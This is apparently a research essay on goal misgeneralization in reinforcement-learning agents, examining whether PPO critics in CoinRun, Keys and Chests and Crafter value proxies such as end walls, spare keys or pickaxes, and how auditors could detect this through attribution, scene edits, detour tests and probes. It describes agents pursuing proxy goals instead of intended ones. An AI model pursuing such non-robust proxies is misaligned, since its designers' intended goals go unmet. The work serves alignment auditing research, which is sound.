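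A policy can ignore something that the critic values, so the 2021 team examined the critic separately by applying Hilton's attribution tools to the altered levels. The coin mostly lost its positive attribution, and the features became harder to interpret. One feature had clearly represented coins on standard levels, but on the altered levels coins appeared in the example images for several features, sometimes with buzzsaws and sometimes with coloured ground, and no feature seemed to detect coins regardless of their surroundings. The team considered these results somewhat inconclusive and found it clearer to plot the value estimate over one whole run. The estimate reacted far more strongly to the approaching right wall than to anything else. It may also have reacted to the coin, but the team wasn't certain.

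Hilton replied that the agent was undoubtedly best described as trying to reach the end of the level, but he raised several problems with the attribution results.

One problem was that the analysis had mixed two versions of the game. Hilton's network had learned on the original version, which shows the agent's speed with small grey squares in the corner, while the altered levels came from a later version without them. The altered levels therefore differed more from the network's training images than the team had realised. This could matter especially for the coin, because the network's coin feature also responded to the speed display when the agent was running right at full speed. Hilton pointed out that he had published networks for both versions, so the team could check how much the mismatch mattered.

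He also objected that the team had used the altered levels both to choose the important features and to measure their attribution. If the coin's attribution had only become weaker, the team might not have chosen the coin feature, and the coin would have seemed to have no attribution. He proposed choosing the features on standard levels and then measuring their attribution on altered ones.

The example pictures could also mislead, because they show only the inputs that activate a feature most strongly. A feature that gives coins a small weight might have coins in nearly all of its examples. Hilton thought this had happened in his own work, where one feature's examples all showed buzzsaws although the network often used the feature for platforms without buzzsaws.

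His most useful question for an audit was where in the network the coin lost its attribution. The early layers might respond less to a coin that isn't beside the end wall, in which case the critic partly fails to detect it. Or they might detect the coin as before, while the later layers give it less weight. He guessed that both were happening. The difference matters because a critic's failure to recognise a coin in mid-level doesn't show that it is indifferent to coins.

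### The comparison over 950 images

In the 2022 version of the same team's work, Koch and colleagues ran a simpler test of the critic. They took 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin in view and some without, and averaged the critic's output for each combination of stage and coin visibility. The critic's value estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere. Whether a coin was visible made no significant difference at any stage.

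This comes close to a cut-route comparison, with the end of the level in place of the key. The most informative images show the end of a level with no coin in sight. The correct estimate for these is close to 0, because either there is no coin and no reward can follow, or the coin is somewhere behind the agent and this policy is unlikely to go back for it. Armstrong and colleagues show an agent stuck jumping against the right wall with the coin visible behind it. Yet the critic's average estimate for the images without a coin in sight was about as high as when the coin was there.

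The comparison is less clean than the one with keys. Pictures from early in a level are a poor baseline, because in the normal game a coin lies ahead, off screen. A null result for the coin also doesn't mean its effect is exactly zero. In Hilton's network, the mistaken coin raised the estimate by 3 points, and an average over pictures that differ in many other ways could easily hide an effect of that size. The high value at an empty end wall, like any residual, could be a mistaken prediction of a coin.

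Comparing stages of a level also can't show whether the critic responds to the wall, the scenery or something else that appears only at the end. To investigate this, Koch and colleagues used gradient maps of the critic's output. The maps highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin, and occasionally enemies and buzzsaws too. The researchers looked only at the size of the attributions because the signs were hard to interpret, with buzzsaws sometimes appearing to raise the value. They said one could conclude from the maps alone that the wall seemed more important than the coin, but not that the coin was unimportant.

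Comparing these results with those of 2020 also calls for caution because they come from different networks. The 2022 team trained its own agent on the later version of the game, with a larger architecture and a tenth as many steps. Its maps used plain gradients, which can miss a feature whose effect has levelled off, instead of integrated gradients on a hidden layer. So the 950 images don't show that Hilton's team was wrong to report positive attribution for the coin. Hilton's critic may have assigned some value to coins while the later one assigned almost none.

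### How correlated features share credit

Hilton and colleagues had noticed the underlying problem in 2020. Some of their attributions had the wrong sign, and their best guess was that this happened because certain things in the game almost always occurred together, such as the coin and the long wall at the end of every level. In their toy example, the value estimate should rise by 2% when the end of the level comes into view. The critic could add 1% for the coin and 1% for the wall, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. Either way, the effect in training is much the same.

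The split matters once someone separates the two objects. The table adds two more rules that fit the training levels and shows the attributions integrated gradients would give for each at the end of a standard level, using a baseline that contains neither object.

| Rule for the 2% rise | Attribution at a standard level's end | Coin alone | Wall alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for coin, 1% for wall | coin 1, wall 1 | 1 | 1 |
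| 3% for coin, −1% for wall | coin 3, wall −1 | 3 | −1 |
| 2% for wall only | coin 0, wall 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2% only if both are there | coin 1, wall 1 | 0 | 0 |

Attribution gives the correct reading of the first three rules, and for those rules it also predicts what would happen if the coin moved. But it can't distinguish the first rule from the last, just as it couldn't distinguish 5k + 5c from 10kc.

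The findings from Hilton's tools seem to fit the last rule best, in which the coin matters beside the end wall but matters little elsewhere. Even the background shape that the network mistook for a coin was next to a wall. This reading is tentative because of the problems Hilton raised. The 950-image comparison seems to fit the third rule better, since the end of the level kept its value without a coin.

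#### Which split does training choose?

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) offers the most systematic evidence on how such splits arise, although in mazes rather than CoinRun. Brown and Young trained PPO agents to reach an object of a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross. Colour and shape always appeared together, so either could predict the reward. They then gave each agent mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, with 100 runs for each of 276 pairs. A single score for each object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs. Shape usually influenced the choice more than colour.

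Their model assigns each feature a *salience*, roughly how readily the network learns to value it. In the model's simplest form, two features that always occur together and start with no value share the credit in proportion to the squares of their saliences. The saliences are squared because salience affects both how fast a feature's internal weight grows and how much that weight adds to the value. In the toy example, equal saliences give the wall and the coin 1% each. If the wall is three times as salient, it gets nine tenths of the credit, or 1.8%, and the coin gets 0.2%.

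Values learned earlier also affect the split, because training in the model changes the weights only as much as needed for their sum to reach the 2% target. With equal saliences again, if the agent has already learned to give the wall 2%, the sum is right from the start and the coin gets nothing. If it starts with 2% for coins and −2% for walls, perhaps because walls have mostly been in its way, the sum is 0 and must rise by 2 percentage points. Each feature gains 1 point, which leaves the coin at 3% and the wall at −1%. Hilton's odd-looking split can therefore come from ordinary learning.

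Brown and Young observed this kind of blocking in their agents. When the goal of a second stage of training shared a feature with the goal of the first, agents valued the new feature much less than they otherwise would have. Overall, the order of training mattered less than this suggests, since a version of the model that ignored order predicted the agents' choices nearly as well. Brown and Young measured policies, not critics, and used one random seed per training sequence. Applying their formula to a critic is therefore an extrapolation, but the reasoning behind the formula, that updates stop once the total is right, also holds for value estimates.

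The features that share the credit are sometimes ones nobody would think to list. In a maze experiment from 2021, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow gem, then offered it a yellow star and a red gem. It nearly always chose the star, which looks like a preference for colour over shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) re-examined this kind of choice. A yellow object on a screen is bright in both the red and the green colour channels, so an agent can find it by using either. Which channel the agents in the 2023 study relied on was arbitrary. An agent that relies on the green channel will hardly notice a red object, whatever its shape. One that relies on the red channel may go for the red gem, and will then seem to care about shape. To test this explanation, agents were given a choice between a green line and a red line, and their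 choice predicted whether they would show the apparent preference for shape in the original test.

An attribution map that colours whole pixels would highlight the yellow object in either case. To see the difference, a researcher would have to separate the channels, and so would already have to suspect that the channels matter.

### What attribution found, and what only the moved coin could show

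On the standard levels, attribution established that Hilton's network detected coins and that coins raised its value estimate. This was correct for those levels, but it would be a mistake to infer that the agent wanted coins. Some attributions also had the wrong sign, which led the team to suspect shared credit and to name the coin and the end wall as a likely pair. An auditor who followed up on that remark would have known which two objects to separate in an experiment. I think the best argument for attribution here is that it helps choose the experiment.

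Moving the coin was necessary to show that the policy ignored coins. Standard levels alone also couldn't show whether the critic's positive attribution would persist away from the wall, as the first and last rows of the table illustrate. The strongest evidence about a critic came from the 950-image comparison, which used no attribution, only the critic's outputs for suitably varied images. The gradient maps contributed less, but they pointed to the end wall as the likely source of the high estimates. In a separate experiment with a wall that the agent could pass through, the critic's estimate peaked just in front of the wall, which supports this explanation.

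For some critics, a more careful analysis would have caught the proxy on standard levels. If a critic followed the "wall only" rule, integrated gradients would give the coin no attribution at the end of every level, which ought to alarm anyone who knows that the coin is the only source of reward. But the network that the team examined gave the coin positive attribution, and the agent still ran past it. An auditor relying on that attribution would have approved the agent.

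The same difficulty occurs in games simpler than CoinRun. In the tennis-like game Pong, the height of the opponent's paddle correlates with the height of the ball. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) describes a PPO agent that chose correct actions and reached the maximum score in the training game while relying on the opponent's paddle. Such an agent fails to return the ball once the opponent moves differently. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) similarly argues that attribution maps can suggest an agent attends to the relevant parts of the screen without capturing the reasoning behind its choices.

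Later attribution work has not settled the questions Hilton raised about his own network. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applied two other attribution methods to five kinds of CoinRun agent, but each agent interacted with only 10 levels. Hilton's team had found that a network trained on 100 levels seemed to have memorised how long each level took, and that its features focused on irrelevant background objects. So attribution maps of agents trained on only 10 levels are unlikely to show much about the coin.

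A master's thesis from the University of Cape Town, summarised in *How Does an Agent with Multiple Goals Choose a Target?*, gives a further reason to distrust feature names. It studied a small network modelled on Hilton's, trained on a maze game in which the agent collects up to three coloured keys in a fixed order before reaching a gem. When the researcher swapped one object for another at the end of a corridor, the same channels stayed active but at a different strength. Over a run, their activity rose and fell in almost the same pattern for all four objects, with average correlations of 0.96 and 0.93 in two of the layers. The thesis examined how the policy chose its target, not the critic's estimates. But if a critic encodes objects in this way, a channel labelled "coin" may also carry information about other objects, in which case attribution to that channel would not be attribution to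 the coin.

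## Do critics notice when a resource has become useless?

The end wall in CoinRun was only next to the coin, whereas a key opens chests. Researchers have seen agents keep collecting keys after they had more than they could use. This behavior doesn't establish whether a critic also values the extra keys highly, and the best evidence on that comes from another game.

### More keys than chests

Langosco and colleagues built Keys and Chests, a maze game that Matthew Barnett proposed in 2019. An agent collects keys and earns a reward for each chest it opens, which uses up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, while the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. Half the keys in the test mazes were therefore useless, but the agents went out of their way to collect all of them before opening the last chest. Occasionally an agent headed for the top right corner of the screen,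 where the game displays the keys the agent already holds, and spent the rest of the episode trying to collect those while chests remained unopened.

Collecting spare keys lowers the return only slightly. The discount factor was 0.999, so a 50-step detour before the first chest reduces the return by only about 5%. A larger loss requires a worse problem, such as running out of time or getting stuck at the inventory display. Langosco and colleagues found a much lower return in the test mazes than in training, but that comparison is fair only if the agent can open the same number of chests in both.

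Abdel Sadek and colleagues removed this difficulty when they rebuilt the game. Their training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests and their test mazes had 10 keys and 3 chests, so an agent could open at most three chests in either. They measured how many keys the agent carried on average during an episode. An agent that carries more than three has collected keys it can't use. Carrying two or three can be reasonable, since a short detour for a second key can save time on later chests. Agents trained on randomly drawn mazes did badly in the test mazes until about one in ten of their training mazes had many keys.

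### Why an agent might collect spare keys

The policy may simply collect the keys and then open chests. When keys are scarce, this routine is close to the best one, and the policy can follow it without estimating what a key is worth.

Alternatively, the agent may be pursuing chests but ignoring how many there are. In training, nearly every extra key opened another chest, so a critic that computed 10 × keys would have been as accurate as one that computed 10 × min(keys, chests). If so, the agent collects a fourth key for the same reason as the first three, and wrongly expects it to open another chest.

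The remaining possibility is that keys have become valuable to the agent in themselves. This could explain the episodes at the inventory display, where a picture of a key the agent already holds can't help it open anything, but so could a routine triggered by anything key-shaped. Opening a chest uses up a key, so an agent that wanted to hold keys would have some reason to leave chests alone. The agents did open chests, which suggests that if they valued anything about keys, it was getting them rather than holding them. However, they may also have valued opening a chest more than keeping the key.

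The critic's output would help to narrow down the cause of the over-collection. If its estimate stopped rising once the agent had a key for every chest, the over-collection would have to come from the policy's habits. If the estimate kept rising with each spare key, the critic's error would also be part of the cause.

Nobody appears to have published figures on how critics value a resource that has become useless. Langosco and colleagues examined the critic only for CoinRun. Abdel Sadek and colleagues reported returns and keys carried, which describe the policy's behaviour. The Cape Town thesis, summarised in *How Does an Agent with Multiple Goals Choose a Target?*, also described the policy's behaviour, finding that its agent still went for the blue key first about 93% of the time in a maze with no locks.

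### Editing the world in Crafter

The closest test of a critic comes from Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game similar to Minecraft. The agent gathers materials, makes tools, eats, drinks and fights off creatures on a map that changes every episode. It earns a reward of 1 the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, plus 0.1 for every point of health gained and −0.1 for every point lost. Many achievements depend on earlier ones. The agent needs a wood pickaxe to mine stone, a stone pickaxe to mine iron and an iron pickaxe to mine diamond. *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (2021), which introduced the game, says that making an iron pickaxe requires wood, coal and iron, with a table and a furnace nearby.

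In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) trained a PPO agent on this game and froze it after 10 billion steps. They then recorded 10,000 more episodes, picked out particular moments, changed one or two things in each and read off the critic's estimate. Because the agent's input was a list of symbols instead of a picture, they could make exact edits, such as deleting a pickaxe from the inventory or turning every visible diamond into stone, without changing anything else.

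The diamond test used the moment just before an agent first mined a diamond, when it was facing the diamond and had an iron pickaxe in its inventory. Removing the pickaxe, the diamond or both produced three other versions of that moment. The critic should give the original the highest value, because it is the only version in which the agent can mine a diamond on its next move. It did so in 3,330 of 3,483 cases, or 95.61%. A critic that ordered the four versions at random would pass 25% of the time. The same test with iron and a stone pickaxe gave a lower but still high rate.

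| What the critic should rate highest | Cases | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in view, iron pickaxe held | 3,483 | 95.61% |
| Iron in view, stone pickaxe held | 6,567 | 87.67% |
| A ripe plant over an unripe one | 1,883 | 99.31% |
| Visible water, when thirst and low health coincide | 9,473 | 82.25% |
| Visible cows, when hunger and low health coincide | 9,692 | 83.24% |

The water test most directly measures whether a critic's estimate reflects that a resource has become useless, because an agent that has just drunk its fill has no immediate need for water. Naderi and colleagues set health to 2 or 9 (the maximum) and the drink level to 0 or 9, and either left the visible water in place or replaced it with grass. For each of the four combinations of health and drink level, they measured how much the water added to the critic's estimate. To pass, a critic had to give the water a positive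 value when the agent was thirsty and in poor health, and a higher value than in the other three conditions.

Most of the failures involved health. At low health, water added more for a thirsty agent than for one with a full drink level in 98.47% of cases. For a thirsty agent, water added more at low health than at full health in only 85.63% of cases. So this critic almost always lowered its valuation of water when the agent no longer needed it. The pass rate doesn't measure how close to 0 the valuation fell, and the correct value would be somewhat above 0 anyway, because the agent will get thirsty again.

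Naderi and colleagues also ran the tests on copies of the network saved during training. The pass rate for an achievement could be erratic before the agent had ever managed it, and rose as the agent began to succeed, as one would expect from TD learning. The agent was late to learn to collect diamonds, doing so in 0.7% of episodes after 100 million steps, 14.9% after a billion and 30.5% after 10 billion.

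### What a high pass rate can hide

The four versions of the diamond scene are the ones the cut-route comparison calls for, with the pickaxe in place of the key and the diamond in place of the chest. But Naderi and colleagues report how often the expected version came top, and a critic can pass that test while giving a useless pickaxe a large residual value. Let k be 1 if the agent holds the pickaxe and c be 1 if a diamond is in view:

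| Critic | Both | Diamond only | Pickaxe only | Neither | Passes? | Residual value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10kc | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes | 0 |
| 5k + 5c | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 | yes | 5 |
| 9k + c | 10 | 1 | 9 | 0 | yes | 9 |
| 10c | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | no | 0 |

The test detects the critic that Naderi and colleagues had in mind, one that rates any visible diamond highly whether or not the agent can mine it (the last row). It can't detect the opposite error, which is the one that matters here. A critic that computed 9k + c would score 100% while giving the pickaxe nine tenths of its value when no diamond is visible.

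The choice of moments also makes the test easier. In each one, the agent was about to succeed, so training had taught the critic to expect a reward on the next move in the unedited scene. The critic's ranking of that scene above three altered versions doesn't show how it would value a pickaxe carried through a cave far from any diamond. The edits aren't perfectly neutral either, since the agent can mine the stone that replaces a diamond.

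All of these results come from a single trained agent. The 95% confidence interval for the diamond test (94.92% to 96.27%) covers only variation between episodes. It does not measure how much the pass rate would vary between agents trained the same way from different random seeds.

### Fuller inventory, lower estimate

Another finding from the same study makes a critic like 9k + c seem unlikely. Over an episode, the critic's estimate started high, fell quickly and then stayed near 0. The network had no memory, so Naderi and colleagues suspected that it inferred how far the game had gone from the agent's inventory. They took a scene with an empty inventory and added wood, a wood pickaxe, stone and a stone pickaxe, one after another. The estimate generally fell as the inventory filled.

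To test this on a larger scale, they took one moment a fifth of the way through each of the 10,000 episodes and another four fifths of the way through, and swapped their inventories. In 89.06% of the pairs, the late inventory lowered the estimate in both the early and the late surroundings. The figure is 89.96% without the 100 pairs whose inventories were identical, where the swap could make no difference.

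Most items in the agent's inventory late in an episode earned a reward when the agent first got them and won't earn it again, and the critic's estimate falls accordingly. If having an iron pickaxe lowers the estimate when no diamond is in view but raises it when one is, the critic can't just be adding a fixed amount for each object. Naderi and colleagues don't report how often the pickaxe's effect changed sign in the diamond scenes, although the outputs they collected would show it.

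The swap could still hide a residual because it changes 12 inventory entries at once. A critic could overvalue one tool but give a lower total because of the other eleven.

#### Is the lower estimate a mistake?

Naderi and colleagues found one case where the inventory effect seemed to interfere with their method. When stone was in view, the critic typically gave a lower estimate if the agent had the wood pickaxe needed to mine it than if the agent didn't. They treat this as a limitation of their method with very common resources, and warn more generally that the inventory heuristic can distort the critic's estimates.

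It may not be an error, because making a pickaxe is itself an achievement. An agent without one still appears to have that reward ahead of it. Suppose an agent with a pickaxe can mine its first stone on the next move, for a reward of 1. An agent without one makes the pickaxe on the tenth move and mines the stone on the twentieth. With this agent's discount factor of 0.99, those two rewards are worth

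0.99⁹ + 0.99¹⁹ = 1.74

at the start. On the other hand, everything after the stone now comes 19 moves later. If those later rewards are worth R at the time of mining, the agent with the pickaxe has a value of 1 + R and the agent without it 1.74 + 0.83R. The agent without the pickaxe is better off if R is below about 4.3. So the lower estimate could be right when the agent has little left to achieve and wrong when it has a lot.

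The same reasoning applies to the diamond test. Naderi and colleagues dropped 21 scenes in which the agent had the materials to make another pickaxe, because a critic might rate the scene without a pickaxe highly for that reason. But an agent can also go and find materials. If it could make a new pickaxe within 48 moves and get back to the diamond within another 48, the two discounted rewards would be worth more than the single reward for mining the diamond at once. The second pickaxe would earn nothing in the actual episode, since the agent had already made one, but the critic's estimate is based on an inventory with no pickaxe. Some of the 153 failures may therefore be reasonable estimates. A stone pickaxe takes only wood and stone, so it is usually easier to replace, which might partly explain the iron test's lower pass rate. Naderi and colleagues point out that the two tests also used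 different sets of scenes.

Therefore, 0 is the wrong benchmark for a residual in Crafter. Suppose that with no diamond in view, the correct estimate is 0.3 with an iron pickaxe and 0.9 without one, because an agent without the pickaxe can still earn the reward for making it. The correct residual is then −0.6. A critic that overvalued the pickaxe by 0.4 would have a residual of −0.2, and an auditor who looked only for positive residuals would miss the error.

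### The pickaxe after the diamond

Even without any editing, the iron pickaxe in Crafter becomes useless once the agent collects a diamond. Collecting a diamond is the only achievement that requires the pickaxe, and it gives a reward only once. The agent still carries the pickaxe afterward, and the diamond in its inventory shows that the reward is no longer available. The agent reached this point in 35.0% of the recorded episodes.

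According to Naderi and colleagues, the critic's estimate drops to approximately 0 once the agent has the diamond. This is the most direct evidence available that a critic can stop valuing a means once the end it served is gone. An estimate that stayed near 1, the reward for the diamond, would be hard to reconcile with that conclusion.

A small residual could still be hidden, because the correct estimate at this stage can be slightly negative. An agent in full health has to lose a point before it can regain one, and the discount makes the later +0.1 worth less than the earlier −0.1. Walking into lava ends the episode with no penalty, and 69.0% of the recorded episodes ended that way. In 71.84% of those, the critic's estimate just before the end was below 0. An overvalued pickaxe could raise such an estimate by 0.1 and leave it close to 0, which would look normal.

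It is also an easy case. The agent had been collecting diamonds in a fair share of its episodes for billions of steps, so the critic had many chances to learn that little reward follows. The agents in Keys and Chests had almost no chance to learn that a key can be useless. In the version by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, the episode ends when the agent has opened as many chests as it can, so the agent never walks around with a spare key after the last chest. It could encounter a useless key in training only in the rare maze where the randomly placed walls enclosed it with a key but no chests.

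### The comparison that would measure a residual

A first step in Crafter needs no new training. Someone with the estimates for the 3,483 diamond scenes could already calculate how much they differ between holding and not holding a pickaxe when no diamond is in view, and publish the average and spread of that difference. To get a benchmark, they could restart the game from each edited scene, let the frozen policy play on and average the returns. In scenes without a pickaxe, they would have to set the game's achievement record to show that the pickaxe has not yet been made, to match the critic's input.

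Properly separating means from end would require training a new agent. The designer would remove the reward for making an iron pickaxe, so that the pickaxe was worth having only for getting the diamond, and add the list of completed achievements to the agent's input. An auditor could then keep the scene the same and change only two inputs, whether the agent has the pickaxe and whether it has already earned the diamond reward. Once it has earned that reward, the pickaxe should add no value. However, without the pickaxe reward, the new agent might take much longer to learn to make one, and even the original agent, which had that reward, usually failed to get a diamond.

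Keys and Chests is the better place to start, because keys never earn anything there and the agent can see the whole maze. No chest can be hidden out of view, so a key in a maze without chests is worth exactly 0. The version by Abdel Sadek and colleagues also stores keys, chests and inventory in separate layers of the input, which makes each of them easy to edit. The auditor would take a critic trained on mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests, clear the remaining keys from the floor, and vary the number of keys carried and the number of chests. With a reward of 1 per chest and ignoring delay, the estimates should be:

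| Keys carried | Correct value, ten chests | Correct value, one chest | Correct value, no chests | Critic that only counts keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

With ten chests, the correct critic and the one that only counts keys give the same estimates. With no chests, the residual is the estimate for three keys minus the estimate for none, and dividing it by three gives the residual per key. The column for one chest shows whether the critic distinguishes a useful key from a spare one when both are in the inventory.

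In training, the network saw inventories of up to three keys but never a maze with fewer than seven chests left. Cutting the number of chests from ten to four gives a rough idea of how much an unfamiliar chest count affects the critic's output. An agent with three keys can still open three chests, so apart from some extra walking, its value should hardly change. If the critic's output changes by 1 anyway, a residual of 1 in the maze without chests is no evidence about keys.

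Repeating the experiment with a dozen random seeds is realistic, because each ordinary training run in this game took Abdel Sadek and colleagues about an hour on one graphics processor. They also trained agents with different shares of many-key mazes, from none to all. Measuring the residual across that range would show whether it disappears at about the same point as the over-collecting, when one maze in ten has many keys. If the agents stopped over-collecting keys while their critics still assigned spare keys a high value, or the other way round, the critic would be a poor guide to the behaviour it helped to train.

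## Does the critic's valuation predict what the agent will pursue?

A PPO critic never chooses an action. It affects the agent's behaviour only during training, through the advantage. In its simplest form, the advantage of a move from state s to state s′ is the TD error:

A = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

If the advantage is positive, PPO raises the probability of that move in that state. If it is negative, PPO lowers it.

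### How a valuation reaches the policy

Suppose a critic outputs 6 when the agent holds a key in a maze without a chest, and 0 when it holds nothing. With γ = 0.9, picking up the key has an advantage of 0 + 0.9 × 6 − 0 = 5.4, although the game gives no reward for it. PPO therefore makes the agent more likely to pick up keys in such mazes. The forum discussion *RL training processes create actors, not graders* also includes the observation that actor-critic training strengthens actions that lead to states the critic rates more highly, even if those actions never helped to earn reward.

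In practice PPO usually looks further ahead than one move. *Start Classifying* (2026) gives the standard formula, called generalized advantage estimation. If δ₀ is the TD error for the present move, δ₁ for the next one, and so on, the advantage is

A = δ₀ + γλδ₁ + (γλ)²δ₂ + …

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the later moves count. While the agent carries the useless key, the critic's output stays at 6, so each later TD error is 0.9 × 6 − 6 = −0.6. These small losses offset the initial gain. The advantage of picking up the key is 5.4 if λ is 0, about 1.9 if λ is 0.95, and exactly 0 if λ is 1.

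The same cancellation makes potential-based shaping harmless. Here the critic's value is the potential. If the key did lead to a value of 6, the later TD errors would average 0 and the advantage would be 5.4 for any λ. A mistaken estimate therefore trains the policy as effectively as a correct one only when λ is 0, so an auditor needs to know λ to judge how much harm a residual could have done.

The policy also learns only from differences between moves. If the agent starts the game with a useless key and can't drop it, every move has an advantage of −0.6, so the residual doesn't favour any of them.

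Some other kinds of agent use their value estimates whenever they act. Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* describes value iteration, which spreads value back from rewarding states until the estimates stop changing. The agent then chooses the action that leads to the state with the highest estimate. Programs that search several moves ahead and score the resulting positions with a value network also use their estimates when choosing a move. For these agents, a value of 6 for a useless key is a direct reason to fetch it, even over a coin that gives a reward of 3.

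Turner argues that reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and that agents won't generally come to pursue reward itself. He limits the argument to methods such as PPO, in which the policy acts without comparing value estimates.

### The wall that the agent walked through

Langosco and colleagues tested whether a CoinRun agent's policy and critic agreed by putting a wall at the end of the level that the agent could pass through. The critic's estimate was highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin usually is. The agent carried on to the right all 114 times it reached the wall, so the true rate at which it does this is very likely above 97%. A policy that pursued what the critic rated highly would have stopped just before the wall, or come back after passing through it.

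The researchers concluded that the policy had learned to move right and the critic had learned to value being at the wall, but neither had learned to value the coin. They called the policy's goal a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy".

An agent that chose its moves by this critic's estimates would have stayed at the wall, even if the high estimate there only meant that a coin should be about to appear and the agent found none. The critic gave lower estimates beyond the wall, and with a discount factor of 0.999, waiting barely reduces the value of future reward.

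The mismatch can arise even when training works correctly. On standard levels, moving right generally brings the agent closer to the coin and raises the critic's estimate, so PPO reinforces moving right. The episode ends at the coin, so the policy never receives an update about what to do beyond the wall. "Move right" and "go to the wall and stop" earn the same reward in training, so the policy can learn either.

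Because of this gap, a bad agent can pass an audit of its critic. The critic may correctly output 0 for a key in a maze without chests while the policy still fetches the key. The policy could have learned this entirely from correct advantages. Walking towards keys was a good move in every maze with a chest, and the policy may do it wherever there is a key. Langosco and colleagues also point out that an agent could misgeneralize even if its critic had learned the true value function.

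The audit can also wrongly flag a harmless agent, because a critic may output 6 for a useless key that the policy ignores. For example, if every training maze had a chest, the mistaken estimate was never used in a training update, and the policy may have learned to head for chests and pick up keys only when it needs them.

Separate networks leave more room for such differences. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* found that when the policy and critic don't share a representation, the policy's representation tends to focus on information relevant to choosing actions, while the critic's specialises in value and in how the environment changes. If the best move is the same with one chest left as with five, the policy can choose it without recording the number of chests, but the critic needs that number to estimate value. Finding the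 number among the critic's features therefore wouldn't show that the policy uses it.

### Do an agent's values sit in its critic or its actor?

Participants in an online AI alignment forum have debated this question, using humans as the main example. One of them proposed that human preferences come largely from a critic-like system in the brain, with dopamine carrying its training signal. If an AI system worked this way, developers could examine its values by checking how highly its critic rated an idea, and perhaps edit the rating directly, without having to understand the rest of the network.

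Another participant replied that heroin would strongly excite a person's reward system, yet most people who have never taken it don't want it. The actor learned this aversion over a lifetime of other experiences. Someone who studied the reward circuitry in isolation would wrongly conclude that the person valued heroin. The same participant added that some of a critic's ratings may only guide the actor towards useful behaviour and not reflect what the finished agent wants.

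The proposer accepted that habits can run without the critic but thought the critic still explained the aversion to heroin. When people plan, they imagine the consequences, and the critic rates withdrawal and poverty very low. Learned behaviour also follows the critic's valuations, apart from errors of generalization, because the critic trained the actor.

Both sides accept that the critic trains the actor and that some behaviour bypasses the critic. They differ mainly over how often the agent uses its critic when making a choice. A frozen PPO policy never does, so the objection applies in full. The exception for errors of generalization is also large here, because an audit for useless keys is a search for those errors. The proposer's argument is much stronger for an agent that imagines outcomes and picks the one its critic rates highest.

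### Testing the policy for a price

An auditor can also test the policy directly. One proposal from alignment researchers is to place the agent in an unfamiliar environment with several proxies, things that correlated with reward in training, arranged so that moving toward one takes the agent away from another. The auditor then varies the distances. If the agent never takes a detour for a proxy, it hasn't come to value that proxy at all.

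Suppose an agent can open a chest worth 10 on its third move, or fetch a spare key first and open the chest on its seventh. After discounting, the direct route is worth 8.1 and the detour 5.3, so an agent that fetches the key gives up 2.8. The auditor can estimate roughly how much the agent values the key by lengthening the detour until the agent stops taking it. If the agent takes the detour however long it is, it is more likely to be following a routine, such as collecting every key before opening a chest, than weighing the key against the delay.

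The detour has to reduce the agent's discounted return substantially. With the discount factor of 0.999 used in Keys and Chests, the same four extra moves would reduce it by only 0.04, so taking them would be weak evidence of how much the agent values keys.

A detour that loses reward shows that the policy pursues the key but doesn't show why. An agent that wrongly expects the key to open something will take the detour too. An agent that ignores the key may just have failed to recognise it in an unfamiliar place. Like the critic test, the detour test therefore has difficulty distinguishing an agent that wants the key for itself from one that expects it to be useful, but it measures the behaviour the auditor is worried about.

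The group that suggested this test planned to use CoinRun to find out whether an agent valued only coins, a few of the things that had correlated with coins, or all of them. They later switched to text adventures played by language models, which they expected to be more informative.

#### The Minecraft agent with free diamonds

Watching ordinary play can't replace such a test. OpenAI trained an agent that could sometimes make a diamond pickaxe in Minecraft. The earlier steps, such as gathering wood and making simpler tools, are usually part of the fastest route to it, so an agent that valued every step for its own sake would play much like one that valued only the diamond pickaxe.

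Karolis Ramanauskas separated the two by giving the agent a full stack of diamonds at the start of the game. The agent still began by punching trees and making basic tools, instead of turning its diamonds into as many pickaxes as it could.

This is weak evidence that the agent had come to value the steps. The designers had rewarded the intermediate steps during training, so the agent may only have been doing what earned reward. It also played unreliably and may have been confused by an unusual inventory. Some of the wood was necessary, since a diamond pickaxe requires wooden sticks and a crafting table as well as diamonds, so only the simpler tools were clearly superfluous. A better experiment would train an agent without rewards for the steps and give it everything it needed for the diamond pickaxe.

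#### Looking inside the policy

Researchers can look for a policy's current target in its activations instead of watching its behaviour. They often use a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that predicts some fact from a weighted sum of a layer's activations. The Cape Town thesis used linear probes on its agent in Heist, the game with three coloured keys and a gem. Probes on the third convolutional layer identified the agent's current target with 99.3% accuracy.

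The researcher could also change the agent's target. The agent usually went for the blue key first, but adding the same constant to every activation in the fourth convolutional layer made it go for the green key first 94% of the time. A negative constant sent it to the red key, but only 52% of the time at best. In another test, the researcher zeroed activations in the parts of the map the agent was supposed to avoid. This redirected the agent every time, although its path was open.

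These interventions give an auditor evidence about what steers the policy, which the critic's output can't provide. They don't show whether the agent values a key for itself, since it could pursue the blue key only as a step towards the gem. The findings also come from one small network in one game, mostly at a single point in training.

High probe accuracy can be misleading without a baseline. Another researcher trained a transformer with about 5 million weights to play Craftax, a more complex game based on Crafter. Probes could predict from its activations which item it would gather or which achievement it would complete next. But probes given only the game's raw observations did just as well, because an agent's surroundings and inventory usually make its next step obvious. Pushing the activations in the directions the probes found didn't make the agent pursue other goals.

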